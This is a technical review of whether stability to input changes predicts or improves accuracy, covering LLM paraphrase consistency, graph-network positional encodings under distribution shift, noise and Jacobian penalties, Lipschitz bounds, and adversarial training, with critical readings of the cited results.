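On GSM8K, the more accurate models almost always had fewer conflicts. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 had the fewest conflicts of the models in the table but was right less than 1% of the time. GPT-4.1 was far more accurate but had seven times as many conflicts. In a related test on part of SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 declined to answer 95% of the questions. A model that nearly always declines is stable because its response rarely changes with the input, which is also true of a model that always picks the same option.

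Overall accuracy can also hide instability. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% on the original wording. It also scored 16.9% when Faghih and colleagues took the most common result for each question across all wordings. But the two results differed for 23% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others.

The same caution applies to *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), which measured stability as the loss of accuracy after rewording. On the harder of two sets of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 89% and Mistral-7B scored 75%, but they were almost equally stable, each losing 6 or 7 percentage points.

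A model's consistency under rewording may not show whether it has seen a question before. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared predictions for paraphrased sentences from the models' training data with predictions for newer, unseen ones, and found that consistency was no higher on the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark, its consistency may therefore not show the gap between its accuracy on that benchmark and on new questions.

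## Do stable graph networks do better on unseen graphs?

The image and language studies compared networks that differed in many ways at once. With graphs, researchers can make a narrower comparison by keeping the same message-passing network and changing only its positional encoding. Proofs show that the encodings in PEG, SPE and PEARL are stable, under certain conditions, and that those in SignNet and BasisNet are not. If stability helps, the difference should be clearest when the test and training graphs come from different sources.

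### A bound for distribution shift

The 1-Wasserstein distance W measures how far apart two sources of graphs are. It is the average distance between paired graphs when the graphs from one source are paired with those from the other to make that average as small as possible. Suppose half the training graphs are three-node paths and half are triangles, while 20% of the test graphs are paths and 80% are triangles. The best pairing matches 70% of the training graphs with identical test graphs and the other 30%, all paths, with triangles. A path and a triangle are 1.41 apart in matched Frobenius distance, so W is 0.3 × 1.41 = 0.42.

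Let h be the network, with Lipschitz constant B, and let f be the function that gives the correct answers, with Lipschitz constant A. The error at a graph G is e(G) = |h(G) − f(G)|.

1. By the same argument as for a new input and its nearest training example, e changes by at most (A + B)d between two graphs at distance d.
2. The rise in expected error from the training source to the test source is the average change in e over the pairs, for any pairing.
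3. For the cheapest pairing, step 1 limits this average to (A + B) · W.

If A and B are both 0.5, the error in the example can rise by at most 0.42. This rise is measured from the expected error on the training source, so it does not include the ordinary generalisation gap.

Huang and colleagues prove a version for networks that use SPE. If the normalised Laplacian changes by D, the output changes by at most C₁D + C₂√D. The square root comes from the stability proof for SPE, which groups close eigenvalues. Step 3 then needs the average of √D over the pairs, which is never more than the square root of the average D. If f obeys the same inequality as h, the rise in error is at most

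2C₁W + 2C₂√W

Replacing the average of √D with √W gives a much larger value when only a few graphs change. If 1% of the pairs have D = 1.41 and the rest are identical, the average of √D is 0.012, but √W is 0.12.

The constants are also very large. With 32 eigenvectors, a single weighting φ(λ) = λ, and Lipschitz constants of 1 for the other parts of the network, 2C₂ is about 10,000. The theorem then guarantees a rise in error below 0.1 only if W is less than about 10⁻¹⁰. C₁ is finite only if the eigengap at the cutoff never becomes too small, and D compares only graphs with the same number of nodes. The theorem gives a reason to expect error to rise less with a stable encoding, but it doesn't predict the size of the rise.

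### The correct answer has to be stable too

Huang and colleagues state the theorem without any condition on f, but in the proof they assume that f belongs to the same family of functions as the network and is therefore equally stable.

A condition like this is necessary. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for every training graph and 1 for every test graph, however similar the graphs are. A network that always outputs 0 is perfectly stable, but its error rises from 0 on the training graphs to 1 on the test graphs. The assumption is strong for drug binding, because replacing one atom can determine whether a molecule binds to a protein.

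Chuang and Jegelka use a theorem by Jian Shen and colleagues (2018) that does not require f to be stable:

error on test source ≤ error on training source + 2K · W + λ

K is a Lipschitz constant that holds for every network in the class under the Tree Mover's Distance (TMD), and λ is the lowest total error on the two sources that any of these networks achieves. The proof compares h with the network h* that achieves this lowest error. The difference |h − h*| has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2K, so its average rises by at most 2K · W from one source to the other, and the errors of h* contribute λ. Researchers can estimate W from unlabelled test graphs, but λ depends on the labels.

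This proof works for the average absolute error, but Chuang and Jegelka state the theorem for the share of wrong predictions, where the proof fails. Dividing every network's scores by 1,000 makes K a thousand times smaller without changing any prediction, so K · W cannot limit how many predictions become wrong.

We can test whether similar graphs tend to have the same correct label. Chuang and Jegelka trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to label each graph using its TMD from the training graphs. At the best of four tree depths, it labelled 92.2% of MUTAG molecules correctly, compared with 89.4% for a GIN. On PROTEINS, a collection of protein graphs, it scored 75.2% and the GIN scored 76.2%. The method couldn't do this well if graphs close in TMD had unrelated labels, though there may be many exceptions.

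### New molecules from the same source

Huang and colleagues compared the encodings on ZINC, a set of 10,000 training and 1,000 test molecules. The task is to predict a score based on how a molecule divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. Every encoding fed the same kind of GIN, and the models had roughly similar numbers of weights. Kanatsoulis and colleagues later added PEARL. The table gives mean absolute errors, averaged over four random seeds. (The PEG rows don't quite add up in the original either.)

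| Encoding | Eigenvectors | Stable? | Training error | Gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | yes | 0.151 | 0.026 | 0.177 |
| PEG | 8 | yes | 0.109 | 0.038 | 0.144 |
| PEG | all | yes | 0.149 | 0.034 | 0.188 |
| SPE | 8 | yes | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
| SPE | all | yes | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.069 |
| R-PEARL | none | yes | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.070 |
| B-PEARL | none | yes | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.064 |
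| SignNet | 8 | no | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.103 |
| SignNet | all | no | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.085 |
| BasisNet | 8 | no | 0.051 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| BasisNet | all | no | 0.068 | 0.099 | 0.156 |

Every stable model has a smaller gap between training and test error (0.041 or less) than every unstable one (0.050 or more), but stable models do not always have lower test errors. SignNet is unstable but has a much lower test error than PEG, which is stable, because PEG cannot fit the training molecules well. The network without any encoding has the smallest gap but one of the highest test errors.

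PEG fits poorly because it ignores the eigenvalues. When it uses all the eigenvectors, its distances contain no information about the graph, and its error is close to that of the network without an encoding. When Huang and colleagues removed the eigenvalues from SPE, its test error rose from 0.069 to 0.123.

Huang and colleagues describe their key finding as a trade-off in which less stable encodings fit the training data better but do worse on test data. Their table doesn't support this as a general rule. SPE is more stable than SignNet and BasisNet and fits the training data at least as well. SignNet is less stable than PEG but does better on the test data.

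B-PEARL's lead over SPE is small and may be partly due to tuning. Kanatsoulis and colleagues tried several filter lengths for PEARL and kept the best, whereas their SPE figures are identical to those Huang and colleagues had published.

The encoding made little difference on Alchemy, a set of molecules with 8 to 12 atoms. Errors ranged from 0.108 for SPE to 0.114 for PEG, with 0.110 for BasisNet and 0.112 for no encoding.

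SignNet also did well on two sets of Reddit discussions, whose graphs average 430 and 509 nodes. Kanatsoulis and colleagues report that SignNet with eight eigenvectors assigned 94.5% and 59.3% of discussions to the correct forum, compared with 94.5% and 60.6% for R-PEARL. A GIN without an encoding scored 91.8% and 56.9%. SPE and BasisNet ran out of memory.

### Varying the stability of one encoding

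Switching from one encoding to another changes more than stability. Huang and colleagues therefore also varied SPE by itself on ZINC, with eight eigenvectors and eight weightings. They did this in two ways:

- They set an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of each small network inside SPE. For a limit C and k layers, they scaled the weight matrices to norm 1 and then multiplied by C^(1/k) at each layer.
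- They made each weighting a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, and raised the number of pieces from one to six.

A higher limit or more pieces lowered the training error and widened the gap. Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the test error, which is roughly the sum of the two. The test error falls as long as the training error drops by more than the gap grows, so the less restricted version is not necessarily worse on new molecules.

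They also measure stability in this experiment by the gap itself, rather than by how much the output changes when a graph changes. This makes the finding that less stable models have wider gaps circular. The experiment does show that loosening the restrictions widens the gap.

Neither restriction controls the stability of the whole network. The limits apply only inside SPE, so the GIN that receives the encoding can still amplify changes in it. The number of spline pieces measures flexibility rather than steepness. The single cubic 1,000λ³ has a slope of 12,000 at λ = 2, while a spline with six flat pieces has a slope of 0. A more flexible function can overfit even if it is not steep. Deleting a bond from each test molecule and measuring the change in output would help separate the effect of instability from that of flexibility.

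### New kinds of molecule

DrugOOD is a benchmark for distribution shift in drug discovery. The task is to predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. In one test set, the molecules differ from the training molecules in scaffold (core structure), size, or the assay (laboratory test) that measured their activity. A second test set comes from the same scaffolds, sizes or assays as the training data.

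The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table combines results from Huang et al. and Kanatsoulis et al., averaged over five random seeds.

| Encoding | Same scaffolds | New scaffolds | Same sizes | New sizes | Same assays | New assays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 68.0 | 93.6 | 66.0 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
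| PEG | 86.2 | 69.2 | 92.7 | 66.0 | 92.6 | 72.0 |
| SPE | 88.1 | 69.6 | 92.7 | 66.0 | 92.9 | 72.5 |
| R-PEARL | 88.0 | 69.2 | 93.9 | 65.9 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| B-PEARL | 87.6 | 69.5 | 93.3 | 66.6 | 90.8 | 71.2 |
| SignNet | 86.7 | 66.4 | 93.2 | 64.0 | 92.4 | 72.3 |
| BasisNet | 78.4 | 66.3 | 85.5 | 60.8 | 89.4 | 71.7 |

SignNet's results are the best evidence that stability helps here. SignNet scores slightly higher than PEG on familiar scaffolds but 2.7 points lower on new ones, and the standard deviation between seeds is only about 1 point. It also does worse than using no encoding on new scaffolds and new sizes.

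The BasisNet results are weaker evidence. BasisNet is almost 10 points behind SPE even on familiar scaffolds, although Huang and colleagues describe all the models as comparable on data from the training source. Its standard deviation on new scaffolds is 5.7 points, so its average there is very uncertain. Besides being unstable, BasisNet is handicapped by untrained weights for eigenspace dimensions that never occurred in training.

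The Wasserstein bound limits the rise in error, not the final error. BasisNet had the smallest rise in all three tests. On new scaffolds its score fell by 12.1 points, compared with 18.5 for SPE and 20.3 for SignNet. But its score was already low on familiar molecules, so it had less room to fall. Comparing models only by this drop would therefore favour a model that performs poorly on both familiar and new data.

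Every model except BasisNet lost 17 to 20 points on new scaffolds and 27 to 29 on new sizes. The differences between encodings are much smaller, so most of the loss must have causes other than the encoding.

The figures for new sizes also probably contain a copying error. The rows for PEG and SPE have the same average and standard deviation, to two decimal places, on three of the four data splits, and their averages on the fourth are 66.01 and 66.02. Kanatsoulis and colleagues repeat these averages but add a result for SPE with eight eigenvectors, which scored 65.7 on new sizes, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The stable encodings thus seem to do little or no better than no encoding when the size changes.

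Kanatsoulis and colleagues suggest that B-PEARL beats SPE on graphs of new sizes because its stability bound grows more slowly with graph size. But the lead is only 0.6 points, less than B-PEARL's standard deviation, and it depends on the doubtful row.

On new assays, SignNet scored second to SPE, and all the scores were close. Huang and colleagues explain that a new assay mainly changes how molecules relate to their labels. Their bound does not cover this case, because it assumes the same function f for both sources.

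### Missing links in a different network

Wang and colleagues tested much larger shifts. They trained models to predict missing links in one network and ran them on another. For example, they moved models from one citation network to another and between networks of Twitch users who speak different languages.

The closest comparison is between PEG and VGAE, a link predictor built on a GCN. Both received the original node features plus coordinates from Deepwalk, which places nodes close together if random walks often visit both. VGAE treats the coordinates as ordinary features, while PEG uses only their distances and inner products. A third method, SEAL, labels the nodes around each possible link by their distances to its two ends. The table gives AUC scores for models trained on the test network itself or on another network.

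| Test network (other training network) | VGAE, same | VGAE, other | PEG, same | PEG, other | SEAL, same | SEAL, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer (Cora) | 80.0 | 76.5 | 91.7 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Pubmed (Cora) | 85.3 | 65.6 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 97.2 | 89.6 |
| Twitch Portuguese (Spanish) | 88.3 | 71.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| Twitch Russian (English) | 84.6 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 92.3 |

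On average, VGAE lost about 10 points when the training network changed, while PEG lost nothing. A transformer that used Laplacian eigenvectors with random sign flips lost between 5 and 16 points. PEG with Laplacian eigenvectors kept its performance in three of the four cases but fell from 92.5 to 82.6 on Citeseer.

These results are stronger evidence about symmetry than about stability to small input changes. Deepwalk runs separately on each network, so the first coordinate in Cora has no particular relation to the first coordinate in Pubmed. A model that relies on individual coordinates will fail on Pubmed even if its output changes very smoothly with its input. PEG avoids this by using distances and inner products, which stay the same when the coordinates rotate. PEG's stability theorem doesn't apply here because it covers Laplacian eigenvectors, not Deepwalk, and only pairs of graphs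 with the same number of nodes.

SEAL uses no coordinates but did about as well as PEG, so good transfer does not require a positional encoding. SEAL is slower, though, because it computes new distances for every possible link. On COLLAB, a large network of scientific collaborations, testing took 51 seconds with SEAL and about 1.5 seconds with PEG.

### Predicting the loss of accuracy

If the Wasserstein bound reflects how models behave in practice, a model should lose more accuracy on graphs further from its training graphs. Chuang and Jegelka tested this on PTC, a dataset that records whether chemicals cause cancer in male mice, female mice, male rats or female rats. They trained three-layer GINs on one group and tested them on the other three. The Wasserstein distance based on the TMD had a correlation of 0.71 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.49 for the older graph distance from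 their MUTAG experiment.

Four groups give only 12 combinations of training and test data. The distance is the same in both directions, so only six different distances are available to explain 12 losses, and the lead over the older measure is uncertain. In addition, a chemical may cause cancer in rats but not in mice. No distance between molecules can detect that kind of shift, which appears in the theorem through λ.

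To test a shift in size, they sorted protein graphs by number of nodes into eight groups of 125. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained on the largest proteins and tested on smaller ones, and 0.83 in the opposite direction. However, the TMD matches every extra node with a blank tree, so it tends to grow with the difference in size. A count of the nodes might have predicted the losses just as well, but they did not include this comparison.

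Correlations also don't show whether the bound is tight. In their plots for the protein experiment, Chuang and Jegelka rescaled the distances so that the largest equalled the largest loss of accuracy.

### Larger graphs

A network can also transfer to a larger graph of the same kind. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues proved that if the encoding converges, a graph transformer gives similar outputs on two large graphs sampled from the same surface, because both outputs approach that of the same ideal transformer.

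This happens more slowly on surfaces of higher dimension. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 nodes reduces the bound on the spacing of the sampled points by a factor of about 7 on a two-dimensional surface but only about 1.5 on a ten-dimensional one. The theorem covers only the network's outputs, so the error stays low only if the correct answers on the larger graph follow the same pattern as on the smaller one.

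In experiments on citation and social networks, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues found that transformers with encodings from a graph network, such as R-PEARL, transferred better to larger graphs than transformers with eigenvector encodings. This result is consistent with their theory, but it is unclear whether a citation network resembles a sample from a smooth surface, as the theory assumes. The theory is a better fit for their other application, estimating shortest paths across terrain.

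SignNet performed about as well as R-PEARL on a far larger graph. Kanatsoulis and colleagues used a Stack Exchange database with about 38 million nodes to predict which posts each user would comment on over the next two years. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the correct posts appear near the top of the predicted list. R-PEARL scored 13.9%, SignNet with eight eigenvectors 13.8%, and the model without an encoding 12.5%. In predicting which posts users would link together, R-PEARL and SignNet both scored 10.9%, compared with 10.7% without an encoding. These results do not support the conjecture by Wang and colleagues that unstable encodings do more harm on larger graphs, although a direct test would also have to vary the number of training graphs.

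## Does making a network more stable improve its accuracy?

Training the same network with and without a stabilising method, then comparing the errors on unaltered test data, is a more direct test than comparing different networks. The ZINC experiment with SPE came close to this, but it varied flexibility as well as stability.

### Noise as a derivative penalty

One of the oldest methods adds fresh random noise to every training input and keeps the correct answer the same. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for squared loss and small noise, this amounts to a penalty on the network's derivatives. For a network with one output f(x) and a correct answer t, the argument goes as follows:

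1. Let the entries of the noise ξ be independent, with mean 0 and variance s². For small noise, f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f · ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ, where ∇f is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives.
2. Squaring f(x + ξ) − t and averaging over the noise gives (f(x) − t)² + s²‖∇f‖² + s²(f(x) − t) · tr H, where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H.
3. Without noise, the best f(x) is the average correct answer at x. The noise shifts this optimum only by an amount proportional to s², so near the optimum the last term averages to something proportional to s⁴, which is negligible.
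4. Training therefore minimises the average of (f(x) − t)² + s²‖∇f‖².

With several outputs, ‖∇f‖² becomes the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The third step assumes a large training set and a flexible network.

This penalty can reduce accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is 3x, the average of x² is 1, and the network is f(x) = wx. Training with noise then minimises (w − 3)² + s²w², so w = 3/(1 + s²). If s² is 0.1, w is 2.73, and the average squared error is 0.07 even with unlimited data. The noise makes the network more stable but less accurate, because the correct answer changes with x.

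Training with mild noise had little effect on accuracy in a recent image experiment. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) multiplied each input value of the CIFAR-10 training images by 1 + κZ, where Z is a standard normal random number. A convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered test images stayed at about 71% when κ was 0.2 and fell steadily as κ increased further.

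The direction of the noise can matter more than its size. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, trained small networks on points from six curved surfaces in three dimensions, including the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral. Ordinary noise can push a point off the sheet towards the next layer, where the correct answer may be very different. The table gives the test error relative to training without noise.

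| Noise on the Swiss roll | Relative test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary noise in all directions | 1.00 |
| Noise in the plane that touches the sheet | 0.62 |
| Noise along the shortest paths on the sheet | 0.47 |
| Random walk on the sheet | 0.46 |

According to Bishop's argument, noise in the tangent plane penalises only the slope along the sheet, so the network's output can still change steeply from one layer of the sheet to the next. On the other five surfaces, no kind of noise changed the error by clearly more than the variation between runs, although the comparison used the best noise level for each method.

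### Label-preserving changes

Bishop's calculation also applies to data augmentation. For a small label-preserving change along a direction v, with a random size of variance s², the penalty is

s² · (v · ∇f)²

This augmentation penalises only the slope along v. If the correct answer doesn't change in that direction, the correct function has a penalty of zero, so augmentation doesn't pull the network away from it. Random noise is an inefficient substitute because almost none of the noise added to a photograph lies along any one direction.

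The gain in accuracy can be large. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Gao Huang, Zhuang Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 110-layer ResNet mislabelled 13.6% of CIFAR-10 test images when trained without augmentation and 6.4% when trained with random shifts and mirror images. The derivative formula doesn't cover mirror images, because mirroring is not a small change, but the network can still learn from them that a cat facing left is the same kind of animal as a cat facing right, which the original photographs don't show.

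### Jacobian penalties

It is also possible to add a derivative penalty to the loss directly, without noise. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises each layer separately. If a layer computes φ(Wz + b), its Jacobian is W with row i multiplied by the slope of φ at unit i. Its squared Frobenius norm is therefore

Σ φ′(aᵢ)² · ‖Wᵢ‖²

where aᵢ is the input to φ at unit i and Wᵢ is the corresponding row of W. DREG adds the average of this quantity over the layers to the loss.

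Martnishn compared six methods in 960 training runs of small fully connected networks, across eight datasets, four nonlinearities and five random seeds. Five datasets were clean. The other three were MNIST with 40% of the training labels corrupted, heartbeat recordings with strong added noise, and Yelp reviews. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Method | What it restricts | Clean datasets | Messy datasets |
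|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 77.39% | 74.42% |
| Input-gradient penalty | slope of the loss | 77.41% | 74.61% |
| Weight decay | size of all weights | 77.47% | 74.55% |
| Dropout | reliance on single units | 77.56% | 74.86% |
| DREG | Jacobian of each layer | 77.61% | 75.19% |
| Spectral normalisation | largest stretch of each layer | 77.11% | 75.30% |

On clean data, the best method gained 0.22 percentage points of accuracy and spectral normalisation lost 0.28. DREG's largest lead over the average of the other methods was 1.29 points, on MNIST with corrupted labels. This fits the earlier finding that a network needs a steep function to memorise wrong labels. These results concern accuracy only. Martnishn calls the difference between the clean and messy columns robustness, but the columns contain different datasets, so the difference does not measure how much any network's output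 changes with its input.

A Jacobian penalty can also be too strong. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) considers a classifier whose scores near an input are Jx + b, where J is the Jacobian. If J is zero, the scores equal b, and no two scores can differ by more than √2 · ‖b‖. Weight decay keeps ‖b‖ small, so such a classifier cannot separate the classes by much.

### Limits on the weights

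The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so constraining the weight matrices controls this bound. Luo reviews several ways to constrain them, including clipping large weights, normalising each matrix by its spectral norm and keeping the matrices orthogonal.

The choice between rescaling a weight matrix and capping its singular values affects what the network can still compute. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. Suppose a matrix has singular values 4, 1 and 0.5, and its spectral norm must be at most 2. Rescaling the whole matrix gives 2, 0.5 and 0.25. Capping only the values above the limit gives 2, 1 and 0.5, which leaves the stretch in the weaker directions unchanged.

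Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, developed such a cap for Muon, a training algorithm whose weight updates have a known maximum spectral norm. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary one with a bound of 7,618.8, and it kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack. But the two networks used different training algorithms, and the researchers chose a pair with equal accuracy, so the comparison shows only that a network can reach the same accuracy with a much smaller bound.

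The results were worse for a transformer with 145 million parameters that predicts the next token in internet text. With a bound below 10, it was right 21.2% of the time, versus 39.4% for an unrestricted baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. In practice, the network was far more stable than that bound allowed. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, while the baseline's was 148,480. A strict limit on such a loose bound can therefore rule out functions that are quite stable.

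The absolute value function shows how this happens. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two weight matrices each have spectral norm √2, so the bound on its Lipschitz constant is 2, although the actual constant is 1. If we scale both matrices down to norm 1, the network outputs |x|/2.

In *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) correct for this. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never positive at the same time, so the paper's bound takes the norm only over sets of units that contain no such opposite pair. For |x|, the bound is exactly 1. They then train networks to minimise the squared error plus λ times this bound.

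If the function being learned is smooth enough, the method provably learns at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, while its expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded however deep the network is. For a function with two inputs and three bounded derivatives, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.75), where n is the number of examples. Limiting sensitivity therefore need not slow learning as n grows, but the theorem doesn't establish which method has the lower error for a given n.

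Their simulations used 500 examples of three known functions, with one or two inputs and four levels of noise in the answers. They set aside a fifth of the examples to choose the depth and the penalty. They measured sensitivity as the largest ratio of output change to input change for steps of 0.005. The penalty reduced sensitivity in all 24 settings, by 31% to 75%. The table shows some of the settings.

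| Function | Inputs | Noise in answers | Change in sensitivity | Change in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | 0.4 | −56% | +2% |
| Additive | 1 | 0.1 | −55% | +28% |
| Product of cosines | 2 | 0.1 | −54% | −11% |
| Recursive | 2 | 0.4 | −71% | −17% |
| Additive | 2 | 0.4 | −64% | −26% |

Shi and colleagues highlight the first row as an example of much greater stability with almost no loss of accuracy, but it isn't typical of all the settings. With one input, the penalty raised the error in ten of twelve settings, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in one. With two inputs, it lowered the error in all twelve. The same number of examples covers a square much more thinly than a line, so the unpenalised network can fit the noise more easily. In five of the two-input settings, the penalised network was even less sensitive than the correct function but still had a lower error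 than the unpenalised one.

### Graph networks trained for stability

Cerviño, Ruiz and Ribeiro (2021), in *Training Stable Graph Neural Networks Through Constrained Learning*, minimise the average loss on the original graph subject to the condition

average loss on changed graphs − average loss on the original graph ≤ C · ε

where ε is the size of the changes. In practice, they minimise (1 − λ) times the original loss plus λ times the loss on randomly changed graphs, and raise λ whenever the network violates the condition. This restricts the loss rather than the output, so a network that is equally bad on both graphs satisfies it. If λ rises above 1, the formula even rewards a higher loss on the original graph.

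They tested the method on the MovieLens film ratings, training with relative changes of up to 0.2. The table gives the root mean square error of a two-layer network on test data, averaged over ten splits.

| Size of change at test time | Ordinary training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| 0.0001 | 0.858 | 0.827 |
| 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.832 |
| 0.2 | 1.123 | 0.848 |
| 0.5 | 2.033 | 0.950 |

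The constraint made a large difference on strongly altered graphs and almost none on the original graph, where the standard deviations are above 0.11. The constrained network's first entry is odd because a change of 0.0001 should hardly affect the error, and making the change a hundred times larger barely affected it. The first entry may come from a different evaluation.

Arghal and colleagues instead restrict the filters, so they need no examples of altered data. They require every filter's frequency response to stay below a limit c at the graph's eigenvalues. After each training step, they project the filter's coefficients back onto a set meant to satisfy this condition. For graphs that change over time, they impose the limit on a random sample of eigenvalues. According to their theorem, with five coefficients per filter, 2,488 samples are enough for the limit to hold on at least 95% of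 the eigenvalues, with 95% confidence.

The projection has an error. It rotates the list of frequency responses and then limits the largest entry, but a rotation can change the largest entry. For example, turning (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41). For filters with K coefficients on a fixed graph, the procedure therefore guarantees only a limit of √K · c.

Arghal and colleagues tested the method on finding the source of a signal spreading through a fixed network, and on steering a flock of moving agents that communicate only with their neighbours. In the source-finding task, the restricted network lost very little performance on clean data and stayed accurate as noise increased. It did about as well against worst-case noise as a network trained specifically for that attack. In the flocking task, it did nearly as well as the attack-trained network.

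*Topologically-Stabilized Graph Neural Networks* (Losic, 2025) adds topological features and a penalty to a GIN. The features record the distances at which parts of a graph join up and loops appear. Since path lengths in these graphs are whole numbers and Losic uses only distances from 0.4 to 1.2, the features amount to counts of nodes, separate pieces and loops that triangles do not fill. The penalty applies when random edge edits change the class scores by more than a constant times the change in the features.

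| Dataset | GIN, clean | GIN, perturbed | Losic, clean | Losic, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| PROTEINS | 76.2% | 69.5% | 77.1% | 73.5% |
| ENZYMES | 59.5% | 34.8% | 31.7% | 35.8% |
| NCI1 | 82.7% | 72.2% | 78.6% | 75.9% |
| COLLAB | 80.2% | 77.4% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 92.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

The method did better than the GIN on all six perturbed datasets but worse on four of the six clean ones. The results on the perturbed datasets are probably too favourable because, in the published algorithm, the test deletes edges from the graph but still gives the network topological features from the intact graph. For COLLAB and REDDIT-BINARY, which have no node features, the network also receives the original node degrees. This could explain why accuracy on REDDIT-BINARY didn't fall.

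A separate comparison on PROTEINS adds the components one at a time. The GIN alone scored 74.9% on clean graphs and 69.8% on perturbed ones. Adding the stability penalty raised these scores to 75.8% and 73.2%, and using both components raised them to 77.1% and 73.5%. The comparison used a single split with about 223 test graphs, so the full gain on clean data is only about five more proteins classified correctly.

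### Training on worst-case changes

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the nearby one that has the highest loss. If each pixel can move by at most ε, the loss rises by up to about

ε · Σ |∂loss/∂xᵢ|

because every pixel can move in its own most harmful direction. The method therefore acts roughly like another derivative penalty. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) uses a theorem by Kevin Roth, Yannic Kilcher and Thomas Hofmann (2020) on this connection to motivate its own Jacobian penalty.

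Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported that a wide ResNet labelled 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The added stability also may not extend to kinds of input change that weren't used in training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network against changes of limited Euclidean norm. The network's accuracy was 90.0% on clean images and 84.0% under that attack, but only 7.6% under an attack of limited maximum norm. Adding a penalty based on Gaussian noise raised its average accuracy over twelve attacks from 46.0% to as much as 49.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

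### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which it must. The label is +1 or −1, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
- Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise of variance 1.

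The average of the weak features has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse them all, which reduces this accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can be 99% accurate on unmodified inputs and also stay accurate under the attack. To reach 99%, it must follow the weak features in at least 80% of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right, look exactly like those cases, so the classifier gets at least 80% of them wrong and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

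Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap as they do in this example. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. A classifier can then choose the class that contains the nearest possible image. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier is always right. For two classes, its score is

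f(x) = (distance to class 0 − distance to class 1) / 2r

which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are 0.21 apart in maximum norm, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack moves each pixel by only 0.031.

This proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited training set, because the construction uses every possible image of each class. Giving each CIFAR-10 test image the label of the nearest training image by pixel distance classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss in practice to training methods that either fail to make the network smooth enough or generalise poorly.

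Later results support part of both positions. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used a much larger network and large amounts of synthetic training data to reach 93.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.7% on attacked ones. The loss of clean accuracy is smaller than in 2017, but ordinary networks still do better on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score only about 90% on attacked images, because some no longer show the original object. The distances between existing photographs do not rule this out, since an attack can produce images that are not in the dataset. In one theoretical model of predicting labels for new nodes in a graph, the conflict between stability and accuracy disappears if the prediction only has to stay the same for as long as the correct label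 does.

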